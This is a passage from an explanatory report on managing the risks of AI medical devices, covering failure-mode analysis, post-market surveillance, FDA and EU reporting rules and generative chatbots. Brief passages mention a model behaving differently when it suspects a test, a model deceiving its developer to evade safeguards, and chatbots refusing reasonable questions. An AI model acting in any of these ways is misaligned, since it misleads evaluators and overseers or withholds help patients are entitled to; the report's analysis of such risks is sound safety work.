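| Train model | Model overfits or underfits | Compare results across different subsets of the data |
| Deploy model | No way to go back after a bad update | Build in a return to a known earlier version |
| Validate model | Test set is unrepresentative and gives false confidence | Test with real-world data |

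A ready-filled list is useful to a team that has never done this before, but some of its pairings of failure and remedy are weak. The suggested remedy for poor feature engineering (choosing and preparing the model's inputs badly) is to document the transformations, which helps someone find the mistake later but doesn't prevent it. Schmitt and colleagues present the template as one part of a larger safety case, and in 2025 they acknowledged that they had yet to demonstrate its benefits in practice.

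*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports lessons from using the method on autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot. It adds a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. The original method began with data requests, but it is hard to rate the severity of a bad data request before working out what the vehicle might hit. The paper also adds a step for constructing the ground truth, which is the labels the model learns from, or the reward signal if it learns by trial and error. It includes new rating scales because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous. "Detection", for example, could mean that an engineer notices a wrong label or that the finished vehicle detects a wrong output. The paper calls the method proven, but none of its four listed contributions is a comparison of models built with and without it.

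In Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), Schmitt said the idea behind the method is that a quality process will give a quality model. The hip detector is a reason for some caution about this. Its developers kept training and test patients apart, fixed the threshold in advance and confirmed most fractures from surgical records, but the model still missed a quarter of the fractures at Stanford. The template does list the relevant weakness, unrepresentative test sets, and testing at a second hospital is the sort of remedy it recommends.

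The two types of record are most useful together. An entry about the development process can fill in the "cause" field of a product record and help the developer identify what to change. But a hospital cannot use it to determine how many patients are at risk or who should read their X-rays in the meantime, and a hospital that buys a finished model usually has no access to the development process.

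## How reports from use are meant to update the file

The record for the hip fracture model lists "any missed fracture in abnormal bone" as a trigger for review. The review happens only if a doctor discovers the fracture, connects it with the model's output from days earlier, and tells whoever keeps the file. *Post-market surveillance*, the collection and review of evidence about a product after people start using it, is meant to make these steps routine.

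The maker collects complaints, incident reports and performance data, and checks whether they show that a record in the file is wrong or missing. If so, it revises the file, changes the product where necessary, and tells users and the regulator. A changed product can fail in new ways, so the maker has to keep collecting and checking this information.

Device makers already have procedures for much of this. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, trade groups point to the clauses of ISO 13485 on feedback, complaints, nonconforming products and improvement.

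### From a complaint to a revised record

If an emergency doctor reports that the model cleared a hip but a scan two days later showed a fracture, whoever keeps the file first needs enough detail to reconstruct the event. In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) use drug safety reports as a template and suggest that a report on an AI error should give the system's version, the hardware and software, the other systems that influenced the result, the sequence of events and the working conditions. Automatic logs often lack the clinical details. A log could show that the hip scored 0.58 against a threshold of 0.62, but only the staff would know that they sent the patient home because the radiologist's report was late.

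The next step is to look for the cause. When doctors suspect that a drug has caused a reaction, they may stop the drug to see whether the reaction goes away, and sometimes give the drug again. Balendran and colleagues propose a software equivalent, which is to reproduce the error, vary the conditions, and test the parts of the system separately. This is much easier than with a drug because running an image through a model repeatedly harms nobody. If the original image scores 0.58 again, the model itself probably missed the fracture. If it scores 0.9, something between the scanner and the model, such as image compression, may have altered the image the first time.

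The maker or hospital then compares the finding with the file. There are several possibilities:

- The file has no record of this failure mode, so somebody has to write one, or put the case on the list of errors to watch if it shows no pattern yet.
- The file has a record, but the estimate is too low. The hip record expects five or six misses a year in abnormal bone. Four in one month would happen by chance less than once in 500 months at that rate, so the estimate would need to change.
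- The estimate is right but a control failed, for example because the radiographer did not mark the hip as abnormal.
- The case fits the record, and the only change is one more item of evidence.

What to do about the product is a separate decision. Balendran and colleagues warn that disabling a system without trying to correct it can disrupt the clinical work that depends on it.

### US reports and recalls

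A manufacturer must report some events to the FDA regardless of what it decides about its own file. The Code of Federal Regulations section *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires a report when the manufacturer has information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again.

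The maker has 30 calendar days to report an event to the FDA after becoming aware of it from any source. Under *21 CFR 803.10* (2014), it has 5 work days if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has requested 5-day reports in writing.

Hospitals have narrower duties. According to MedDeviceGuide's *Medical device adverse event reporting*, they must report a death to the FDA and the maker, and a serious injury to the maker, within 10 working days. They don't have to report malfunctions, so a hospital that notices the hip model missing fractures, but knows of no serious injury, is not legally required to report it.

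The malfunction rule is easier to apply to a broken pump than to a model. FDA regulations define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A hip model with a stated sensitivity of 95.5 per cent is expected to miss four or five fractures in every hundred, so one miss is consistent with its specification. Only a series of misses would show that something had changed, and the doctors who see them may work different shifts or at different hospitals. The rule on deaths and serious injuries applies even without a malfunction, but somebody still has to connect the death or injury with the model.

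If the maker corrects or removes a product to reduce a risk to health, it generally has 10 working days to tell the FDA. If it decides that a correction is not reportable, it must keep a record of its reasons. Many of these actions count as recalls. For a model, a recall might consist of an update or a new instruction. RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices* explains that users do not necessarily have to stop using a recalled product or return it. Most recalls are voluntary, though the FDA can order one.

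### European device rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation explicitly links surveillance to the risk file. Article 83 requires the maker to use surveillance data to update its assessment of benefits and risks and to improve its risk management. The maker must have a surveillance plan for each device. For all but the lowest risk class, it must also write a periodic safety update report that summarises the findings and any action it took. Makers of devices in the two highest classes, IIb and III, must update this report at least once a year, and makers of class IIa devices must do so at least every two years.

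A serious incident requires a separate notice to the authorities within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health.

The regulation also requires *trend reports* on events that are too minor to report one by one. The maker must report a statistically significant increase in their frequency or severity if it could significantly change the balance of benefit and risk. It must define in its surveillance plan how it will recognise such an increase. Suppose the hip model's false alarms double after a hospital updates its X-ray equipment. Each false alarm may lead only to an extra scan for the patient, but the maker might still have to report the increase. Trend reporting fits failure modes better than the other duties described here, because it concerns a repeated tendency rather than a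 single event.

The European Commission proposed looser rules in December 2025. Makers of class IIb and III devices would update the safety report after the first year and then every two years, or when something significant changes, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). For a model retrained every three months, a two-year report could cover eight versions. The deadline for reporting less severe serious incidents would rise from 15 to 30 days (A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*). The proposal was still going through the legislature in March 2026 (Open Legal Blog Archive's *Medical devices*, 2026), so the existing limits still applied then.

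### The EU AI Act after the delay

The EU AI Act extends similar duties beyond medicine to *high-risk* systems, which include many that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, as well as AI in some regulated products. Article 72 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. Article 9 requires the provider to use those data in its risk management.

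Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A hiring system that unlawfully rejects applicants because of their ethnicity could therefore cause a reportable incident, although it might cause no harm as device regulation defines it. Providers again generally have 15 days to report, but only 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement. The provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should help authorities identify harmful patterns.

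The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their main obligations. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which still applies from 2 August 2026. But these duties concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that define that category do not apply yet, so in practice the duties should begin on the two later dates.

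Even then, many existing systems will be exempt, because a system already on the market on the relevant date doesn't have to comply until its design changes significantly. The exception is high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030.

The amendment keeps the monitoring plan in each system's technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan, which would leave providers of Annex III systems three months to use them.

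For medical devices, Article 73 adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights, because the device rules already cover injuries. Medical Device Network reports that a Commission proposal of December 2025 would remove medical devices from the Act's high-risk category. The July 2026 amendment made a similar change for machinery but not for medical devices.

### Approving updates in advance

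When surveillance reveals a failure mode, the maker may want to retrain the model. US device law was poorly suited to this, because a significant change to a device normally needs a new FDA review. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* contrasts a hip implant, which stays the same after approval, with software that can learn from new data. The FDA began discussing a different approach in 2019 and issued final guidance in December 2024.

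When a maker applies to market a device, it can include a *predetermined change control plan* that describes its planned updates, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application.

For the hip model, the description might cover retraining on more patients with Paget's disease. The protocol could require a test on 100 abnormal hips that the developers had not used in training, and also set a minimum sensitivity for ordinary hips. The impact assessment would address the risk that the model improves on Paget's disease but gets worse on everyone else. If the new version failed either test, the maker could not release it under the plan. The maker also could not use the plan to extend the model to a new intended use.

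These plans could considerably shorten the time between discovering a failure and correcting it, but they cover only changes the maker anticipated. Nobody suspected a problem with Paget's disease before the audit, so an earlier plan might have allowed routine retraining on new hips without requiring any test on abnormal bone.

The European Commission's December 2025 proposal would let manufacturers agree on such plans with notified bodies, the organisations that certify devices, according to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*.

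### General AI developers and reports from outsiders

California and New York have passed reporting laws for companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's emergency services office. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

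New York's limit is much shorter than the 30 days US device makers normally have, but these laws cover far fewer events. Under SB 53, critical safety incidents include injuries from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines using a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards can also count. A chatbot repeatedly giving patients the wrong dose of a common medicine would normally not count, even if a patient died.

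Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks across their models. SB 53 also requires a report, much like a model card, when they release a new model.

Users and independent researchers often find flaws before the developer does. California's SB 53 requires the state to let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but most flaws are far less serious. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose models, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a way to pass each report to every company it affects. Much of this is borrowed from software security. Coordination matters because one flaw in a foundation model may affect hundreds of products that other companies have built on it. Each company would then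 have to work out what the flaw means for its own users.

These rules and proposals differ in whether they require a maintained record for each system or only a notice when something happens.

| Rules | Maintained record for each system | Notice of particular events |
|---|---|---|
| US device rules | Yes: risk and complaint files | Deaths, serious injuries, some malfunctions, corrections that reduce a health risk |
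| EU device rules | Yes: risk file, surveillance plan and safety report or its equivalent | Serious incidents, significant trends, safety corrections |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes: risk management and monitoring plan | Serious incidents |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No: company-wide safety framework | Critical safety incidents |
| Flaw reports from outsiders, as proposed | No | Any flaw, voluntarily |

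Even where the answer is yes, the record covers the product and not one hospital's installation of it.

### What a year without reports means

Every one of these notices depends on somebody recognising an event and reporting it. The head-scan model from the start of this report shows how much this matters. Before the hospital added its timer, it could expect 10 harms in 20,000 scans. Suppose it does that many scans in a year and that staff report 5 per cent of the harms. Both figures are illustrative. The expected number of reports is then

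10 × 0.05 = 0.5

If harms occur independently at a steady average rate, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one report is

1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.39

The hospital therefore has a 61 per cent chance of getting through the year without a single report, while about ten patients suffer lasting damage. (If exactly ten harms occurred, the chance of a report would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent.)

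Now suppose the hospital adds the timer and receives no reports for a year. If the timer works as predicted in the file, the expected number of harms is only one, and the chance of a year without reports is 95 per cent. But that chance was 61 per cent without the timer. If the hospital initially thought the timer was equally likely to work as predicted or to do nothing, a year without reports should raise its confidence that the timer works from 50 to only about 61 per cent.

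A maker with 100 such hospitals could expect 50 reports a year without the timer, so it would almost certainly learn that the failure mode exists. It still couldn't tell how common the harm is, because 50 reports could be 5 per cent of 1,000 harms or 25 per cent of 200. A sudden rise in reports might only mean that a news story had prompted more people to report, a problem that also affects the FDA's adverse event database.

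### Looking for failures instead of waiting

Active monitoring means checking the system's performance without waiting for anyone to complain. The most direct method is sampled review. In the head-scan example, the model misses 200 thin bleeds in 20,000 scans, so at least 1 in 100 unflagged scans contains one. If a second radiologist rereads 500 unflagged scans chosen at random, the sample should contain about five missed bleeds, and the chance that it contains none is under 1 per cent. Even if the second radiologist overlooks some, the hospital will probably find the problem within a few weeks.

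Unlike complaints, the sample also has a denominator, so the hospital can use it to correct P1. But the sample is too small to detect modest improvements. If retraining halved the miss rate, the sample would contain two or three missed bleeds on average instead of five, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

**Drift checks** look for changes in the inputs or outputs, without anyone having to establish the right answers. If a hospital ran the hip model on 1,000 hips a quarter, 14 per cent of them fractured, the model would flag about 138 with the sensitivity and specificity measured in Adelaide, and 105 with those measured at Stanford. Chance usually moves the count by about 11 in either direction, so a drop of 33 would stand out. The hospital would then have to find the cause, since a quarter with fewer fractures could produce the same drop. The check would miss the problem with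 abnormal bone, because it lowers the count by only one or two a quarter.

**Repeated benchmarks** run the same test cases through the system again. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) recommends them for devices that adapt to new data and could harm patients. It proposes reusing the maker's original test data, to save hospitals the cost of assembling their own, and testing less often as a device proves stable. Repeating the benchmark is a cheap way to check whether an update has damaged the model, but it can't show whether the patients have changed. An unaltered hip model would find 95.5 per cent of the fractures in the Adelaide test set every time, even at a hospital where it was missing a quarter of the fractures in patients there. The paper also allows for tests on a hospital's own data, which hospitals would be unwise to skip.

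One proposal for devices whose outputs vary because of their design is to monitor errors and outcomes in clinical use and compare the totals across hospitals in a shared registry. Participation would be voluntary. The FDA can order a maker to study a marketed device under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, but the agency has acknowledged that this power is limited and that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much.

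How much monitoring the FDA should require is disputed. In 2025 the agency asked for comments on performance measures, monitoring tools and the events that should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted makers to be responsible for it, and device companies opposed requiring monitoring for every device. The companies reasonably argue that a simple, stable device may not justify the expense. But the under-reporting example suggests that complaint handling alone will often miss the failures of a model like the head-scan one.

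The American Hospital Association warned that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff and technical resources for local monitoring, according to 24x7's *AHA urges FDA adopt risk-based oversight AI-enabled medical devices*. Local monitoring would be more important at these hospitals if their patients and equipment differ from those in the maker's tests, as they may.

### The FDA's contract with ECRI

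In late 2026 the FDA hired ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, to help develop a way of measuring how AI devices perform over time in everyday clinical use. ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, described the contract at a conference on 18 November, and ECRI (2026) confirmed the award on 3 December. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI was looking for US hospitals to take part, and that Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. The project has not yet shown which measurements hospitals can realistically collect.

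ECRI also runs a network through which hospitals report problems with medical products. It extended the network to AI errors, malfunctions and near misses in August 2026, according to Pennic (2026), in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*, and had begun to receive reports by November. Reports of near misses are valuable because hospitals have no legal duty to report anything less than a serious injury. If a radiologist happens to open an unflagged scan early and finds a bleed, nobody has to report it, but the case is direct evidence that the model misses such bleeds.

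Schabacker urged hospitals to decide who has the authority to intervene when a device fails before they install it. Somebody has to be able to override a single result, suspend the device across a department, and decide when it is safe to use again. For the hip model, a rule to stop when sensitivity falls below 90 per cent would achieve little if the one person allowed to switch the model off worked only office hours.

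## Which parts of the method fail when behaviour is open-ended

ISO's guidance on machine learning in medical devices, ISO/TS 24971-2, does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI. A large language model is trained on a vast amount of text and writes a reply to whatever the user types. ISO 14971 itself still applies to these devices, so a maker that follows the standard has to keep a risk management file, but does so without the example hazards and other help that ISO wrote for products like the hip fracture detector.

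That help would be hard to write for an *open-ended system*, which accepts unrestricted requests and produces outputs that nobody can list in advance. An illustrative chatbot answers patients' questions about symptoms and medicines in 10 million conversations a year. Its maker built it on a *foundation model*, a general model that another company develops and rents out. The device method depends on six assumptions that hold fairly well for the hip detector and less well for the chatbot.

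| Assumption | Hip fracture detector | Patient chatbot | Verdict for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended use has limits | Reads hip X-rays only | Patients can ask anything | Weakens |
| Someone can list the failure modes | Missed fracture or false alarm | Countless ways to be wrong | Fails for failure modes, survives for hazards |
| Tests can estimate probabilities | A few hundred hips give usable rates | Rare failures matter and tests miss them | Survives for common failures, fails for rare ones |
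| The version is fixed | Same model until the maker replaces it | Another company can change the model | Weakens |
| Someone can recognise an error | Surgery or a later scan settles it | Often no single right answer | Weakens |
| The maker controls the components | Developers trained the model themselves | Maker cannot inspect or retrain the model | Fails for the model, survives for the software around it |

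Some replies to these objections come from the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that is not guidance and sets no requirements.

### An intended use with limits

The chatbot's maker can write a narrow intended use, such as giving adults general information about common symptoms, but patients will not keep to it. A patient might ask what long-acting insulin does and, ten messages later, how many units to inject tonight. The FDA wants advice on conversations that become more directive as they go on, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an answer can become more directive just by becoming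 more specific or personal, and that a line such as "talk to your doctor" may not change that. The maker therefore cannot rely on a disclaimer to keep the chatbot within its intended use.

ISO 14971 requires makers to consider foreseeable misuse because users may not follow the maker's stated intended use. This is harder for the chatbot because it has far more foreseeable misuses. A team could list those of the hip detector in an afternoon, but those of the chatbot include almost any question about health.

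A maker can reduce that number by building limits into the software. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, gives the example of UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. The article describes UpDoc as conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol, meaning fixed rules, on the inside. In a chatbot with that design, the language model could ask for blood sugar readings and explain the insulin dose, while fixed rules calculated it. These limits make the device somewhat less useful, and the FDA would count refusing too many reasonable questions as a failure.

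So the assumption is weaker, but a maker can restore much of it through design choices. It fails completely for a general assistant meant for requests of every kind, because the maker has no narrower intended use to distinguish from misuse.

### Failure modes that someone can list

Developers usually test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. The FDA acknowledges in its discussion paper that for generative AI the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

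Suppose a patient's question involves one of 100 symptoms, one of 500 medicines, one of 50 existing conditions and one of 5 age groups. That gives 12.5 million combinations, not counting different wordings or follow-up questions. A clinician who spent two minutes judging one answer for each combination would need about 200 years of full-time work.

A chatbot can make many kinds of mistake, but they lead to far fewer kinds of harm. Whatever the mistake, the patient is most likely to take a dangerous dose, stop a necessary medicine, put off urgent care or seek unnecessary care. The maker can list these hazardous situations and put a control just before each one. For example, a filter could compare every dose in a reply with a table of safe limits. It would catch an excessive dose whether the model had confused two drugs, misread the patient's weight or invented a number.

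This is a reason to prefer ISO 14971, which starts from hazards, over FMEA, which starts from failures. System-theoretic analysis moves further away from individual failures by looking for unsafe interactions across a whole system. A hazard list can also have gaps. For example, someone whose previous product was an infusion pump would probably not think of coercive language, which the FDA suggests testing for. But a team can reasonably hope to list nearly all the hazards, which it cannot hope to do for failure modes. The chatbot's file should still record the failure modes that testers and users discover, as long as nobody treats the absence of a failure mode from the file as evidence of safety.

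### Probabilities that tests can estimate

Suppose the maker runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no dangerous answer. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of 3,000 clean results is (1 − p)^3000. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.001

The maker can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. In 10 million conversations a year, a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 10,000 dangerous answers. The true number could be zero, but the tests cannot rule out 10,000. If 1 in 100 of those answers led to injury, 100 patients would be injured. To lower the limit to 10 dangerous answers a year, the maker would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

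By the same arithmetic, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean four failures a year for the hip detector, which is used on 4,000 hips, and the worst result would be a missed fracture or an unnecessary scan. The chatbot is used 2,500 times as often, and the harm from one answer can range from a wasted afternoon to a death.

Even the 0.1 per cent limit depends on conditions that a real test may not meet. If the 3,000 conversations are ten rewordings each of 300 questions, the maker may learn little more from them than from 300 tests, for which the limit is 1 per cent. The model can also answer the same question differently each time. If it gives a dangerous answer one time in 50, the maker would have to ask the question about 150 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing that answer.

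The test questions must also resemble the questions patients ask. Suppose the tests are all in fluent English, but 5 per cent of real patients write in a way that the model often misunderstands, and it gives dangerous answers to 10 per cent of their questions. These patients alone would receive 50,000 dangerous answers a year, five times the calculated limit. More tests in fluent English would lower that limit without making it more accurate.

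A language model may also pick up signs that it is being tested, whereas the hip detector gives an image the same score whether it comes from a test set or from a patient in the emergency department. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that a model it tested often considered that it might be in an evaluation. That alone does not show that the model behaved differently, and these were not medical tests. But if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the 0.1 per cent limit applies only to its behaviour in tests.

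One remedy is *shadow deployment*, in which the device processes real patients' inputs while its outputs stay hidden from the people giving care. This works well for a system that answers one question at a time, but a conversation is harder to test this way because the patient never sees the device's replies and so can't respond to them.

Testing still measures common failures well. If 60 of 3,000 representative conversations contain an error, the error rate is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.6, which is precise enough for P1. No such estimate is available for rare and grave failures, so the maker has to judge the risk on severity and put the effort into controls, as the guidance on ISO 14971 already recommends for software faults.

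### One fixed version

The chatbot's behaviour depends on the foundation model, the standing instructions the maker gives it, the documents it looks up and the filters on its replies. A change to any of these can change the answers, and the maker does not control all of them. If the foundation model's developer makes the model more cautious about drug overdoses to prevent misuse, the chatbot might refuse to tell a parent whose child has swallowed tablets how urgent the situation is, even though its version number has not changed.

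The maker can ask its supplier to keep a named version available and to give notice of changes, and it can record the version of every component in the file. It can also rerun the same tests every night, as Innolitics proposed in 2024, to catch a supplier that changes the model without warning. With 1,000 test questions, a rise in the error rate from 2 to 4 per cent would take the expected number of errors from 20 to 40, which would be easy to notice. But a rise in dangerous answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would add only about one a night, and on more than a third of nights the tests would still produce none.

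The maker can also specify less in advance. Hall Render notes that changes to generative systems may be difficult to specify fully in a change control plan. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that US quality rules require new verification when a design changes, while a generative device's performance may drift with no discrete change. A maker with a good contract can still secure a fixed version. Without such a contract, a record describes the chatbot only as it was when last tested.

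### Errors that someone can recognise

When the hip detector misses a fracture, a later scan usually reveals the mistake. Mistakes in the chatbot's advice are harder to identify. If it tells a patient with a headache to rest and see a doctor in the morning, two competent doctors might disagree about that advice, and the patient can't judge it. The outcome doesn't settle the question either, because a patient can recover after bad advice or deteriorate after good advice. The chatbot can also be too cautious. If it sent every patient with a headache to hospital, it would never miss a stroke, but it would fill emergency departments with people who don't need emergency care.

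Some errors are still objective. Anyone with a reference book can check a dose for a child's weight or a conversion from pounds to kilograms. For the rest, the FDA suggests comparing the output with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with what a median clinician would do. This standard is workable but expensive to apply to thousands of conversations, so makers want to use a second language model as the grader. According to Innolitics, which has long argued for such graders, the FDA contemplates this if the grader is independent of both the maker and the model's developer.

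How much work the grader saves depends on how rare the errors are. Suppose 20 of 10,000 conversations are unsafe and the grader correctly classifies 95 per cent of both the safe and the unsafe ones. It will flag 19 unsafe conversations and 499 safe ones. Clinicians who read all 518 will find nearly every unsafe conversation for about a twentieth of the effort of reading all 10,000. If the maker skips that review and relies on the grader's count, it will report a failure rate of 5.2 per cent when the true rate is 0.2 per cent. The assumption is weaker here, but it still holds where clinicians make the final judgment.

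### A maker who controls the components

The developers of the hip detector could retrain it on more patients with Paget's disease. The chatbot's maker usually can't retrain the foundation model and may know little about how its developer trained or tested it, so if the chatbot confuses two drugs with similar names, the maker will probably never learn why.

Device makers have always bought parts from other companies. An infusion pump, for example, contains chips that its maker did not design, but each chip does a specified job, so the maker can test it against the specification. A foundation model has no comparable specification for medical conversations.

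The maker does control everything around the model. It can calculate doses with fixed rules, filter replies, restrict topics, or send some conversations to a nurse. Some of these are design changes and protective measures, which ISO 14971 ranks above warnings. The maker can also test the finished product without knowing anything about the model's internals. So the assumption fails for finding and removing causes, and the maker has to put its controls between the model and the patient.

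### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA published the paper, which contains 26 questions, on 18 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy changes and does not address whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that many companies had expected draft guidance and that formal policy could be months or years away.

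The FDA proposes to assess risk on two axes. The first is what the function does, and it runs from giving information without directing anyone, as a cardiovascular risk score does, through directing someone to act and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising a patient with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, even though the device only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

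Lenz thinks this mirrors probability and severity in ISO 14971, reasoning that less oversight makes harm from a wrong output more likely. The likeness is only partial, because autonomy affects whether anyone catches a wrong output but not how often outputs are wrong. An autonomous function that errs once in a million uses could easily carry less risk than an advisory one that errs once in ten. A maker could use the axes to decide how much evidence to collect, but would still need to estimate the failure rate.

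For evaluation before sale, the FDA borrows from the way doctors qualify. Examiners test a doctor on a range of abilities rather than on every possible patient, and the doctor then practises under supervision. The equivalent for a device would begin with *benchmarking*, which means running many standard tests on the finished product, not just the foundation model. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups.

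| Group | Elements | Examples of what testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within scope; admitting uncertainty | False reassurance, drifting off topic over a long conversation, false confidence |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge; gathering information; calculation; communication | Missed drug interactions, settling on a diagnosis too early, wrong units |
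| Generalisability | Consistency; performance across groups | Different answers to a reworded question, trouble with dialects |
| Agentic ability, for systems that carry out tasks in several steps | Safe planning and action | No human check before an irreversible step |

*Clinical confirmation* would follow. The maker could run the device on past patients' data, deploy it in shadow mode, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge real cases, or carry out a prospective study, which the FDA might not require for every device.

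The comparison with doctors is less convincing as a way to predict how a chatbot will handle untested tasks, though it has the appeal of accepting that nobody can test everything. An exam on a sample of tasks is good evidence of how a doctor will do on the rest, because people who can manage a difficult diagnosis can almost always do the easy parts of the job. Nobody has shown that this holds to the same degree for language models. A chatbot's blind spot also affects all 10 million conversations, rather than only the patients of a single doctor.

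Lenz points out that makers normally derive acceptance criteria from the design requirements, but the FDA does not discuss how to write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for drift. Innolitics strongly supports this approach. It argues that a study before sale tests only one version in one population, costs money that a young company may not have, and cannot reveal failures that appear only in use. Innolitics sells services to device makers and describes the approach as good for industry, but its argument about failures that appear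 only in use is sound.

How well monitoring after sale can protect patients in place of testing before sale depends on how common the failure is. Suppose clinicians review 1,000 of the chatbot's conversations a week, chosen at random. If 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerous, they should see about four in the first month and can act on them, but by then about 800 patients will have received such an answer. If 1 in 100,000 is dangerous, about 100 patients a year will receive one, and the reviewers have only a 41 per cent chance of seeing a case that year. Monitoring can therefore replace some testing for common failures. Neither monitoring nor testing is enough for rare and grave failures, and accepting less evidence before sale would be hard to justify unless the design limits the harm.

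Lenz doubts that the FDA would follow through. Earlier FDA guidance allowed data from use to fill gaps in the evidence for some devices, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

### A confidential file from the model's developer

The FDA suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File to help device makers that build on someone else's model. The model's developer would send the FDA confidential information, which device makers could refer to in their applications with the developer's permission. According to Hall Render, the file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known limitations, failure modes, results on health benchmarks and for subgroups, safeguards, and commitments about updates. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to show that its own device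 was safe and effective.

This is the closest thing in the discussion paper to a failure-mode file for a foundation model, and it would save many makers from each having to obtain the same information. But the developer would give the information to the FDA, and it might not reach the makers. If the developer knows that its model confuses two drugs and tells only the FDA, the chatbot's maker cannot add a control for that failure or enter it in its own risk file. The FDA's reviewers might ask the maker about the failure, which would help, but only indirectly. Hospitals would have even less access to the information.

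Developers may also choose not to take part. The FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the scheme useful. Innolitics hopes developers will compete for medical customers by disclosing more. They might, if enough of their revenue comes from medical devices.

### What commenters told the FDA

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes for planning risk management and evidence. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two makers could otherwise place similar devices differently. It also warns against sharp boundaries on the grid, since makers might design their products to fall just inside a category instead of reducing the risk. This concern is realistic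 and resembles the problem with thresholds for risk priority numbers.

The Chamber objects to testing general "competency", which could suggest that a system has human-like abilities. It would rather makers showed that the device performs particular tasks under its intended conditions, and identified where it is unreliable. This is closer to what a failure-mode file needs. A hospital can identify which patients are at risk from an entry such as "misses urgent symptoms in patients who describe them indirectly", but not from a high overall score for clinical knowledge.

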